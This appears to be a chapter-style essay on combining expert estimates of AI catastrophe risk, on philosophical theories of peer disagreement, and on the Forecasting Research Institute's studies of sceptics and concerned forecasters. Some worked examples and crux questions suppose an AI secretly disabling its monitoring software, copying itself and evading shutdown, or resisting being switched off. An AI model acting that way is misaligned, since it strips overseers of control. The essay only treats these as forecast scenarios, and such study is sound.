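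The mean is the best summary to use when deciding on precautions, provided that someone has checked the extreme answers and the reasons behind them. The median is less misleading in a headline about what experts think. When the two are far apart, as in the MIT-style example of 80 and 20 experts, readers learn more from the gap than from either number.

### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

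All these rules weight every expert equally. Roger Cooke's "classical method" gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) describes its use for a clinical trial in motor neurone disease. Three specialists answered ten seed questions and five about the trial, giving a median, quartiles, a minimum and a maximum for each. Two of the three had helped write the trial's funding application, so a check that did not depend on their reputation or enthusiasm was useful.

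Cooke's method weights experts by two scores, one for calibration and one for information. If experts give quartiles, a well-calibrated expert should find about half of the true answers between her lower and upper quartile. If only one of ten falls there, she is almost certainly overconfident, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about 1% of the time. The information score rewards narrow ranges, since someone who gives enormous ranges for everything can never be proved wrong but tells the analyst nothing.

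However, ten questions are too few to test an expert reliably. An expert whose middle ranges capture the truth only 30% of the time would still get four or more out of ten in about a third of such tests, which looks respectable. According to *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023), performance weighting also often gives nearly all the weight to a small minority of experts, and in many cases to just one. If one member of the panel of five above received all the weight, the pooled estimate would be that person's estimate, which could be anywhere from 0.1% to 50%.

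The main difficulty in weighting experts' estimates of AI catastrophe is finding seed questions that test the right skill. Questions about next year's benchmark scores have clear answers, but in the 2022 forecasting tournament, accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-range risk. Weighting experts by their accuracy on such questions would therefore favour good benchmark forecasters, who may be no better at judging catastrophe. The method is more promising within a causal model, where seed questions can test something close to the knowledge required for the estimates, such as how often criminals succeed in breaking into hospitals today.

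### When an average hides two camps

Pooling assumes that experts are giving noisy answers to the same question from roughly the same picture of the world. Suppose instead that six of 11 experts think AI will remain a controllable tool and give a 1% chance of catastrophe, while the other five expect it to become an uncontrollable agent and give 40%. The mean is 18.7% and the geometric mean of odds is 6.4%, but none of the experts believes either figure. The median is 1%, but it would rise to 40% if one expert moved from the first group to the second.

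A panel in which everyone says 19% would have almost the same mean, but a decision-maker should treat it differently. Those experts share a view of the risk, and more of the same evidence may refine it. For the divided panel, the most valuable evidence would show which camp is right. A policy designed for a 19% risk could be too costly if one camp is right and too weak if the other is.

The simplest check on a pooled figure is a histogram of the individual answers. Recalculating the figure without each expert in turn will show whether it depends heavily on one or two people. The experts' written reasons matter too, because two people can both answer 10% for quite different reasons. If experts who give high estimates also share an answer to some other question, such as whether people could always switch AI off, disagreement on that question may explain why their estimates differ from other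 experts'. Field's survey found clusters of this kind, though they overlapped.

More Delphi rounds may not bring two such camps together, and if they do, the reason may be fatigue or conformity. The MIT team suggests that adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree, might resolve disputes that its three rounds could not.

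## What to do when an equally informed person disagrees

Pooling rules are for an organiser who has a set of estimates and no opinion of her own. A panel member has to decide how far to change her own estimate when a colleague disagrees. Suppose an evaluator has read the published evidence and puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, then learns that a colleague who read the same reports puts it at 40%. She could stay at 10%, move some way towards his estimate, or meet him in the middle at 25%.

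Philosophers mostly discuss disagreement between epistemic peers, people who are equally well informed about a matter and equally good at judging it. Conciliationists hold that someone who learns that a peer disagrees should move their opinion towards the peer's. Defenders of steadfast views hold that it can be rational to keep one's original opinion.

### The restaurant bill and the independence principle

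*Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen 2007) gives the best-known example of such a disagreement. Five friends agree to add a 20% tip to a restaurant bill and split it evenly. Two work out the shares in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right about half the time. Neither is unusually tired or has drunk more wine than the other. Christensen thinks the first friend should now treat the two answers as about equally likely to be correct, although her own calculation may still seem convincing to her.

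She cannot argue that her friend must have made a mistake because the answer is $43. That argument relies on the calculation in dispute. Under Christensen's general rule, which philosophers call the independence principle, anyone deciding which side is probably mistaken must set aside her own reasoning about the disputed matter. She may still use other information, such as her friend's record, the wine, or the tendency of parents to overrate their children.

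Some answers can be dismissed under this rule. If the friend says each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill, the first diner can keep her own answer. She has compared $450 with the total, a check that is far more reliable than mental arithmetic and that her friend has evidently not made. Christensen argues that her feeling of certainty would not be enough. Someone can be 99.9999% sure that a friend's lottery ticket has lost, yet should become much less sure if the friend adds up the numbers on the ticket and says it has won.

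No check as simple as the one that rules out the $450 answer can rule out Yampolskiy's 99% estimate of AI risk or LeCun's figure of effectively zero, though people are often tempted to dismiss extreme estimates in the same way. Each side finds the other's number absurd. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) considers two diners who each find the other's answer insane. If each has had to concede about half of such disputes before, neither should now favour her own answer.

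Elga's main argument for giving a peer's opinion equal weight concerns two friends who judge a long series of horse races without ever learning the official results. Suppose one of them can reasonably be 70% confident that she is right whenever they disagree. After 20 disagreements, she could be 95% sure that she had been right in more than half, and would conclude that she was the better judge. Elga calls this absurd because the friend has learned only that they disagree.

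Christensen gives a further argument for moving all the way to the midpoint between the two views. Suppose a doctor gives diagnosis A 65% and diagnosis B 35%, while a slightly more reliable colleague gives the reverse. The first doctor should treat the patient for B, so she must now think B more likely than A. If a slightly more reliable colleague should move her past 50%, then an equally reliable one should move her to 50%.

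Elga states the rule more exactly. Before thinking an issue through, a person can estimate how likely they are to be right if they and a friend end up disagreeing in particular circumstances. If that disagreement then occurs, they should give the same probability to being right. The probability is 50% if the friend is a peer, but might be 80% if the friend thinks badly in hot weather and the day was hot. The rule also covers advisers whose judgement is better or worse than one's own.

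### General doubt, and a rule that undermines itself

The most common objection to conciliationism is that it would leave people with hardly any convictions. Able and well-informed people disagree about most questions in politics, ethics and philosophy, so anyone who gave all their views equal weight would have to give up her own opinions on these subjects. *Disagreement* (2012) describes the need for such widespread revision as a prominent theme in the literature, though its subtitle, "a good peer is hard to find", suggests one reply.

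Some conciliationists accept much of the result. Kelly's *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* quotes Richard Feldman's view that in a truly symmetrical dispute "suspension of judgement is called for". Christensen replies that large parts of mathematics, science and everyday knowledge are free of such disputes. He thinks that where disagreement is common, people usually have poor evidence or judge it badly, so they ought to be less confident anyway.

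The objection has less force for probabilities than for yes-or-no beliefs. Evaluators who start at 10% and 40% and split the difference still have an estimate, 25%, whereas a believer and an unbeliever who do the same end up with no opinion. An estimate of 25% can justify precautions, and anyone who thinks a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm would want precautions even at a much lower probability.

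Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, raises a problem for the equal weight view, which is that many philosophers reject it. Suppose someone is 90% confident in the view and an equally able philosopher gives it 10%. By her own rule, she should average the two and drop to 50%, and she should drop further if a few more such philosophers disagree with her.

Christensen had already accepted something like this about his own article. He says he should become less confident of its conclusions if half of his philosophical peers read it carefully and remained unconvinced, and he had no independent reason to think that they were the ones who had missed something. This makes it hard to be sure of the equal weight view, but the view could still be correct. The objection also doesn't justify ignoring other people. If the evaluator at 10% is evenly torn between staying there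 and moving to 25%, a reasonable compromise would be about 17.5%.

### Standing firm, or weighing all the evidence

In 2005 Kelly defended a steadfast view, which Elga calls the "right-reasons view". On this view, what each person should do depends on who has in fact read the evidence correctly. If the evidence supports 10%, the evaluator may stay at 10%, and her colleague should lower their estimate to match.

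Kelly imagined two worlds in which philosophers have the same arguments about a much-debated puzzle in decision theory. In one they are evenly split, and in the other they all happen to favour the same solution. Kelly thought a student should be equally confident in that solution in both worlds, because the arguments matter and the number of philosophers who accept it is an accident. Christensen replies that everyone already knows that people might make mistakes, but actual disagreement is evidence that someone has made one.

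The steadfast view risks dogmatism. Christensen imagines a diner whose calculation comes to $43 when 17 people who are excellent at mental arithmetic all get $45. He would be irrational to remain just as confident, even if $43 later turned out to be correct. A doctor who learns that she has taken a drug that causes 99% of people to make mistakes with dosages should likewise have her figures checked, even though she may be one of the unaffected 1%. Under the steadfast view, whoever is right may stand firm, but both people in a dispute think they are right, so neither can use this advice.

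Kelly later gave up the idea that a peer's opinion might count for nothing, and he gave one of the best examples against it. In it, a mathematician finds a valid proof of an open conjecture, but every colleague she consults independently says it is unsound. Kelly thinks she should become less confident with each verdict, including the first, because the verdicts are evidence about whether she has made a mistake, even though they are misleading.

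Kelly now defends the total evidence view, on which a reasonable opinion depends on both the original evidence and what peers concluded from it. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20%, and one person says 20% while her peer says 80%. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 50%, whatever the evidence was. Kelly finds it strange that the evidence should stop mattering once two people have reacted to it. By his reasoning, both should end up above 20% but below 50%, though he offers no formula for the exact figure.

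Kelly's most useful case for risk assessment involves two peers who make the same kind of mistake. Their shared evidence supports a probability of 30%, but one says 70% and the other says 90%. If they split the difference, both will say 80%, which the equal weight view would treat as the reasonable estimate. Kelly objects that two people cannot make an unfounded opinion reasonable by comparing their estimates. Two evaluators could easily end up in this position if the same dramatic incident had alarmed them both, or if the same weak test had reassured them both.

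The weakness of the total evidence view is that a person who misread the evidence usually can't tell. Someone whose estimate is 80% and who is told to give the original evidence its proper weight will think she already has. Kelly points out that peers can at least examine each other's reasons, which is like opening up two thermometers that disagree to see how each produced its reading. But the peers might still be unable to tell whose reasoning is faulty.

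The two theories differ less for AI risk than for mathematics. A valid proof is such strong evidence that a few colleagues' doubts should not outweigh it. Kelly also thinks that the opinions of enough independent peers can outweigh the original evidence almost completely. The evidence about an AI catastrophe is indirect and incomplete, so under either theory an evaluator should move her view a good deal towards a real peer's. She then has to decide whether the person who disagrees with her is a real peer.

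### Are the two sides of the AI dispute peers?

Philosophers' examples of disagreement usually involve two people who have shared all their evidence. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, on a book by the philosopher Jonathan Matheson, notes that in everyday disputes people share only some of their information and it is often unclear who is better placed to judge. The dispute over AI risk is like this. For example, METR's staff have read material that Anthropic redacted, but most academics who comment on the company have not.

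An opponent's opinion still has value when the two sides have unequal evidence. Christensen considers two people who have polled similar samples of the public and reached conflicting results. Their evidence is different but of the same quality, so each should move towards the other's view. If one sample was a little smaller, that person's result should count for a little less. But people can often remove such differences by showing each other what they know, and it makes little sense to estimate the value of a colleague's unseen data if he is willing to share it.

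Experts also differ in their training, as Field's survey showed. The independence principle allows an expert to discount someone's opinion because of a gap in that person's knowledge, as long as the expert can identify the gap without assuming their own conclusion is right.

Disagreements over starting assumptions are harder to resolve. Suppose that before seeing any test results, one person puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 10%. Both then see a result that they agree is three times as likely if the danger is real. The first should move to 2.9% and the second to 25%. They interpret the same evidence identically, yet the higher estimate is more than eight times the lower one.

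People on the two sides also disagree about how to recognise good judgement, and each uses a standard that favours their own side. A forecaster may trust people who have predicted many events accurately and doubt that theoretical arguments about advanced AI are reliable. A safety researcher may instead trust people who understand those arguments, doubting that accuracy over a year or two reveals much about an unprecedented catastrophe.

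Elga describes a dispute about abortion between Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum. Ann considers Beth thoughtful and well informed, but thinks she is wrong about most of the related questions they have discussed, including whether humans have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some dying infants, and how important rights are in ethics. Ann therefore expects Beth to be wrong about abortion even when she sets aside her own reasoning about it, so she does not count Beth as a peer on the subject.

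An opponent could object that Ann should treat all these questions as one large dispute and set aside her views on all of them. Elga answers that Ann would then have too little left to judge Beth by. She might know that Beth is good at mathematics, but her judgement of whether mathematical ability helps with ethics would depend partly on the ethical views she has set aside. Ann would have no definite opinion of Beth's reliability, so the equal weight view would not settle what she should do.

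Philosophers call a disagreement deep when it extends to the standards for settling it. The AI dispute looks deep in places, because opinions on it tend to fall into the clusters that Field found. Someone who expects AI to become an uncontrollable agent might reason, as Ann does, that an opponent who is wrong about switching AI off and about whether it will have its own goals is probably wrong about catastrophe too. The opponent could reason the same way in return.

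If both reason like this, neither has to change their mind, and Elga accepts that people will mostly defer to those whose views on closely related matters resemble their own. He still thinks everyone should consider opposing arguments with an open mind, and that the equal weight view requires much more deference than most people show. His solution explains why the view need not lead to general doubt, but it doesn't much help someone who wants to be confident about AI, because if she has no neutral way to compare her reliability with her opponent's, she has no neutral reason to think she is more reliable.

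The two sides in the AI dispute also have more common ground than Ann and Beth do in Elga's extreme version. Both can read the investigators' account of the Hugging Face attack and check forecasts of benchmark scores against the results. Field's clusters overlap, so many people do not belong wholly to either camp. Elga says that people who share much of their outlook and disagree only about one issue and a few closely linked ones may well be peers, or nearly so. Two AI experts could therefore be peers on how fast AI will improve, even if they disagree about who is competent to judge whether a very capable system would resist being switched off.

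### What two people at 25% should conclude

Agreement needs as much care as disagreement. Suppose two people each give a danger a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Each then finds evidence that is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. Each person's odds become 3 to 9, or 25%.

If two people who each estimate the risk at 25% saw the same evidence, 25% is still the right answer after they talk. Their agreement is a small reassurance that neither misread the evidence, but it gives them no further reason to fear the danger. If they saw independent evidence, each has something new to tell the other, and together they should multiply the original odds of 1 to 9 by three twice, which gives 9 to 9, or 50%.

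| What the two people saw | Combined likelihood ratio | What both should believe |
|---|---|---|
| The same evidence | 3 | 25% |
| Evidence that overlaps by half | 5.2 | 37% |
| Independent evidence | 9 | 50% |

In the middle row, each person knows two equally strong findings, one that they share and one that the other person doesn't have. Together they know three findings, each with a likelihood ratio of √3, or about 1.7. "Independent" means that once someone knows whether the danger is real, learning one finding would not help her predict another.

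The average of 25% and 25% is 25% in every row, so nobody can tell from the numbers alone which row applies. Averaging can also go wrong when the evidence conflicts. Suppose the second person had instead found evidence that is three times as likely if there is no danger. He would have moved from 10% to 3.6%. The two findings cancel out, so both people should return to 10%, but the average of 25% and 3.6% is about 14%. They should therefore exchange reasons before averaging their estimates.

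Treating copied opinions as independent can cause large errors. Suppose five people start at 10% and all move to 25% because they read the same report. The right figure is still 25%, but someone who mistook them for five independent investigators would triple the starting odds five times and arrive at 96%.

People who think hard about their subject also copy one another's opinions. Kelly cites the philosopher G.A. Cohen, who noticed that nearly everyone of his generation who studied at Oxford accepted a distinction between two kinds of truth, while most of those who studied at Harvard rejected it. Cohen could not believe that each group had reached its view independently. Kelly thinks a student who follows a teacher may still be reliable, since the teacher may be a better judge, but their two opinions should count as one.

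Kelly adds that this can be true even if neither person influenced the other. If an observer already knows that two people will respond to some evidence in the same way, she learns nothing new from hearing the second. If ten AI researchers each work out for themselves that METR's time horizon is growing quickly, they have still based their views on one set of tests.

### A procedure for two people who disagree

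The theories of disagreement remain contested, but two people can follow these four steps without first deciding which theory is right.

1. **Record a first view.** Each person writes down a probability and the main reasons for it before hearing the other's, so that later agreement is not just copying.
2. **Compare the evidence.** Each shows the other what she has seen and where it came from. They count a shared source once, then revise their estimates for anything new.
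3. **Locate the remaining difference.** They check that they are answering the same question, then look for the assumption or piece of reasoning on which they still disagree.
4. **Adjust, and say by how much.** Each asks who is more likely to be wrong on that point, without relying on the reasoning in dispute, and moves accordingly. Each then records how far she moved because of new evidence and how far because of the other person's opinion.

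Suppose Ana and Ben are estimating the chance that an AI model will secretly disable its monitoring software within a year. Ana starts at 10% and Ben at 40%. Ben has read transcripts that Ana hasn't. When she reads them, she judges that they are twice as likely to occur if the model will disable its monitoring than if it won't, so she moves to 18%. Ana then tells Ben that a test he relied on was faulty. He had doubled his odds because of its result, so he halves them and drops to 25%.

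They now have the same evidence but are still seven percentage points apart. After discussion, they find that Ben expects the model to have many more opportunities to interfere with the software than Ana does. Neither has worked on such systems or has a better record on questions like this. Each therefore gives the other's judgement the same weight as their own, and both move to about 22%.

Averaging their first answers would have given them 25% and left Ben relying on a faulty test. If they could not agree on who was the better judge of the remaining point, they could stop at 18% and 25% and report both with the reason for the gap.

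Ana's final record would show that she moved from 10% to 18% because of the transcripts and from 18% to 22% because of Ben. Without that record, someone who later collected their estimates might mistake the two 22% figures for independent judgements.

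## What happened when disagreeing experts argued the question out

Ana and Ben closed a gap of 30 percentage points by sharing their evidence and then giving some weight to each other's judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice tested whether real experts on AI risk do the same, with 169 people in 2022 and 22 in 2023. Both times the participants argued for weeks or months and hardly changed their estimates.

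### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and covered AI, nuclear war, engineered diseases and other dangers. About half of the participants were superforecasters and half were specialists. (The Forecasting Research Institute's posts differ on which group had 80 members and which had 89.) The Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages, in which participants forecast alone, then in teams drawn from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

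According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope behind this design was that specialists would know the subjects, superforecasters would know how to forecast, and cash prizes for accuracy would give both groups a reason to settle on good answers. At the end, the two groups still disagreed about AI. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, extinction included, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Specialists gave higher figures than superforecasters for every cause of extinction in the tournament, but the gap was much wider for AI.

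The two groups were closer on what AI would do soon. Specialists expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and superforecasters in 2035, both later than it happened. A five-year difference in expected progress seems too small to explain an eightfold difference in their estimates of extinction risk.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues collected reasons that readers and participants had suggested for the failure to converge. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another participant, Damien Laird, reported that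 team members wrote fewer comments and messages as the tournament went on.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants

The Institute designed its next study, which ran through April and May 2023, to test these explanations. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two specialists, had each given AI extinction a probability below 1% in the tournament and had written good reasons for it. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well. The Institute expected each of them to give a probability above 10%, and found many of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

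The sceptics prepared by reading a series of essays on AI risk, and most attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Everyone argued on an online forum and had a video call every two weeks with a member of the other group, in which each had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

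The question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept either the human population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

| Group | Median at the start | Range at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
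| Concerned | 25% | 4% to 65% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The debate explains little of the small movement in the table. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring. Only one cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. Their median rose slightly but their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so whether the sceptics as a group moved up or down depends on the pooling rule.

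The ranges also show how widely views varied within each group. At the start, the highest estimate among the sceptics was 30 million times the lowest, while the two groups' medians differed by a factor of 250. By the end, the highest sceptic estimate was 2% and the lowest estimate in the other group was 2.4%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* defines catastrophe so narrowly that an AI that took control and left a few million people alive would not count. This accounts for some of the gap, because many sceptics thought that killing everyone would be very hard. But when the Institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%. One reader of the paper thought its focus on extinction might be misleading, because he considered extinction perhaps five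 times less likely than other extremely bad outcomes.

### How much is a crux worth?

A crux is a question whose answer would change what someone believes about the main issue. The organisers and participants came up with about 250 candidates, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. Everyone spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising, and about an hour on each of four. Participants estimated how likely each candidate event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened.

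Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down, and she would raise her estimate of the risk to 28% if that happened. Her risk estimates for the two outcomes, weighted by how likely she thinks each is, must average 20%, so if it doesn't happen she should lower her estimate to (20% − 0.35 × 28%)/0.65, or 15.7%.

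The study measures a question's value by how much its answer would reduce Alice's uncertainty on average. The uncertainty in a probability *p* is −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*), which is zero when *p* is 0 or 1 and greatest at 50%. Using logarithms to base 10, Alice's uncertainty is now 0.2173. It would rise to 0.2575 after a yes, because 28% is closer to 50% than 20% is, and fall to 0.1887 after a no. The average is 0.35 × 0.2575 + 0.65 × 0.1887 = 0.2128, so the question's value is 0.2173 − 0.2128 = 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all 0.2173, so this question has about 2% of the maximum possible value.

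That is a good score for this study, in which the median for each participant's own best question was 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics. A sceptic's low starting point also limits how often she can expect to be persuaded. Someone at 0.1% who thought there was a 20% chance that events before 2030 would take her above 1% would be contradicting herself, because those cases alone would bring her average forecast above 0.2%.

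An alarming event may make a poor crux if it is very unlikely. The median sceptic would raise her estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. But she gave this only about a 0.2% chance, so learning that it had not happened would tell her almost nothing new.

### The best crux closes a twentieth of the gap

Learning the answer to a question can change two people's views a lot without bringing them closer together. The study therefore also measured how much closer, on average, each of the 121 possible pairs of opponents would be once they knew the answer. The table gives group medians for some of the questions. Each column is a separate median, so a row does not describe any one person.

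| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Risk if it happens, concerned | Risk if it happens, sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group concludes that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group agree that there is a solution in principle to the alignment problem | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
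| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| The US government requires tests of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 10% | 21% | 0.1% |

The question about METR was the best at reducing disagreement, ranking first for 49 of the 121 pairs of opponents. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the calculation for a typical pair, given the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, puts the risk at 0.2% and would barely change that estimate either way. Yael puts it at 22.9% and would move to 30.5% after a yes or 19.4% after a no. Their gap of 22.7 points would widen to about 30.3 after a yes or narrow to 19.2 after a no. Blake gives a yes a 15% chance and Yael gives it 31.5%, and pooling these with the geometric mean of odds gives 22%. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, a reduction of one point. On the study's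 logarithmic scale, the question removes 5.35% of the disagreement.

Even this small gain depends on whose probabilities one uses. By Yael's own figure of 31.5%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points. It shrinks only for someone who, like Blake, thinks she overestimates the chance of a yes. The crux is convergent here because Yael has made a prediction that Blake doubts, and she has said she will change her estimate if it fails. Most of the expected agreement comes from worried people becoming less worried after several uneventful years, not from both sides moving towards each other.

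The question about alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, would drive the groups further apart. It was the most informative 2030 question for the concerned group, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered it would not have changed their estimates. For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether, by 2030, the tournament's median superforecaster would put the chance of AI extinction at 5% or more. Each group would be most swayed by a change of mind among people like its own members. The participants probably assumed that if people whose reasoning they trust changed their minds, new evidence had persuaded them. But that leaves the two groups without a judge they both trust, which is the problem Elga's Ann has with Beth.

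The last row of the table shows a large disagreement that is not a crux. The groups put the chance of an American testing requirement at 80% and 10%, but the median member of each would not change their estimate of the risk of catastrophe after learning the answer. The same was true of faster American economic growth. Many participants would change their estimate if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, but not in the same direction. Ten said that such growth would raise their estimate, eight that it would lower it, and four that it would make no difference. Some thought it would show that people could control very powerful AI, and others that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. Settling whether AI will cause explosive growth could therefore leave the participants as divided about the risk as before.

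All these values rest on people's predictions of how they would react, which there are reasons to doubt. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said that two deadly AI incidents would raise the risk to 37%, but after an hour on a similar question, the median was 17%, below where the group had started. Concerned participants often said that new policies would hardly affect their estimates, but three of them then lowered their estimates because policymakers had started paying attention. With 11 people in each group, most of the differences between questions could easily be due to chance. The METR question's lead is one of the firmer results, but the ranking as a whole is too unreliable to use as a list of research priorities.

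### Harm over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the Institute also asked about longer periods and a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI: extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average human well-being to below four on a ten-point scale.

| When one of these outcomes happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
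| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in this period | 60% | 70% |

The last row leaves similar figures for the two groups, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. (The sceptics' figures add up to more than 100% because they are medians of separate answers.) Both groups also thought AI would very likely outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group gave 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450, with three of the 11 sceptics answering "never".

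The sceptics expected obstacles over those centuries. They thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that societies might choose not to use what they had built. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

This agreement is weaker than it looks from the totals, because the question counted any of several very different harms and the groups expected different ones. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that an AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100, while the sceptics gave 0.02%. The sceptics were more worried about a large fall in well-being through human misuse of AI, which they put at 4% and the concerned group put at 2%. Also, nobody has shown skill at forecasting a thousand years ahead. The result does make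 it hard to maintain the common view that one side sees a grave danger and the other sees none. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

### Why did so few people change their minds?

Of the possible explanations for the disagreement, the 2023 study most directly tested ignorance of the other side's arguments, and it found evidence against it. In a final survey, each group listed its opponents' best arguments much as the opponents did themselves. Sceptics could explain why an AI might seek resources whatever its goal, and concerned participants could explain why killing every human would be difficult. Rosenberg and colleagues call this evidence moderate, which seems right, since a person can summarise an argument without appreciating its strength.

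The choice of participants weakens the evidence further. The sceptics had already been through months of debate in the tournament, and their estimates had stayed below 1%. Anyone the arguments had persuaded by then would not have qualified. The study shows that such sceptics are hard to persuade, but experts who had never discussed the subject might have changed their estimates more.

Laird's account suggests that tiredness may have hurt the tournament, but tiredness doesn't explain the 2023 result well, because the sceptics put in more than twice as many hours as their opponents and some participants worked beyond their paid hours. Incentives were weak in both studies, because forecasts about 2100 can't be checked soon enough to reward the people who got them right. In 2023 the Institute paid participants by the hour, whether or not they learned anything. That might explain careless answers,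 but not the consistent difference between the two groups, because careless answers would scatter in both directions.

Different starting assumptions fit the pattern better. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary.

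One concerned participant, under the alias Teshi, noticed that this choice of starting point also changes the calculated risk. Sceptics tended to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, and their opponents listed the things that must go right for it to survive. If a sceptic names five necessary failures and gives each a 25% chance, multiplying them gives a risk of 0.1%. If an opponent names five necessary successes and gives each a generous 95%, humanity has a 77% chance of survival, so the risk is 23%. None of these ten invented probabilities looks extreme, yet the two results are close to the groups' actual medians. Discussing any single step for hours would not reveal that the two people had set up the problem in opposite ways.

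The sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments. Blake said that "reality usually overwhelms theory" when the two meet, and compared the warnings to the fears about computers failing in the year 2000. The sceptics' answers to the METR question give a rough idea of how much this distrust explains. A real demonstration of dangerous abilities would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, so the lack of demonstrations clearly mattered to them. But 1% is still a twenty-fifth of the concerned group's starting figure, so most of the gap in percentage points would remain even if the theory's predictions about AI's abilities came true.

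It is also fairly normal for opponents who work together to change their views only a little. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in other adversarial collaborations whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said that it was complicated. Some of those scholars had run studies together and learned when each side's intuition held, whereas the AI participants had no experiment to run and only one another's arguments to go on.

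Public debates between well-known opponents are harder to learn from, because nobody makes the speakers state what would change their minds. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, tries to work this out from conversations about AI on the Lex Fridman Podcast by sorting the speakers' premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. The same categories are useful for the 2023 study. Whether permanent rule by machines counts as a catastrophe is a matter of definition, and whether explosive growth would be a good or a bad sign is a causal question. The sceptic who wanted the same policies whether the risk was 1% or 25% had no moral disagreement with the other side.

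### Views from before today's systems

These results are old by the standards of the field. Participants in the tournament made their last forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the second study ended in May 2023. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed version published in the journal *Risk Analysis*, but it reports opinions from the same period.

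The Institute's 2026 survey allows a partial comparison. Its median forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2100 were 5% for experts and 2.4% for superforecasters, compared with 12% and 2.13% in the tournament. The experts' median fell from almost six times the superforecasters' to about twice. Nearly all of this change came from the experts' lower median, but the 2026 panel contained different experts with a wider range of backgrounds, so the narrower gap is not evidence that anyone was persuaded.

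The superforecasters' estimate of the risk has hardly changed, although by 2026 they expected considerably more AI progress than before and, on some measures, more than the experts did. If expecting slow progress had been their main reason for doubting catastrophe, their estimate should have risen. This is only suggestive, because different superforecasters may have answered in each year, but it agrees with the finding that short-term questions explain little of the dispute. The estimate also suggests that the sceptics' own best crux is far from being answered yes, because a group that gives 2.4% to the death of a tenth of humanity cannot consistently give 5% to extinction.

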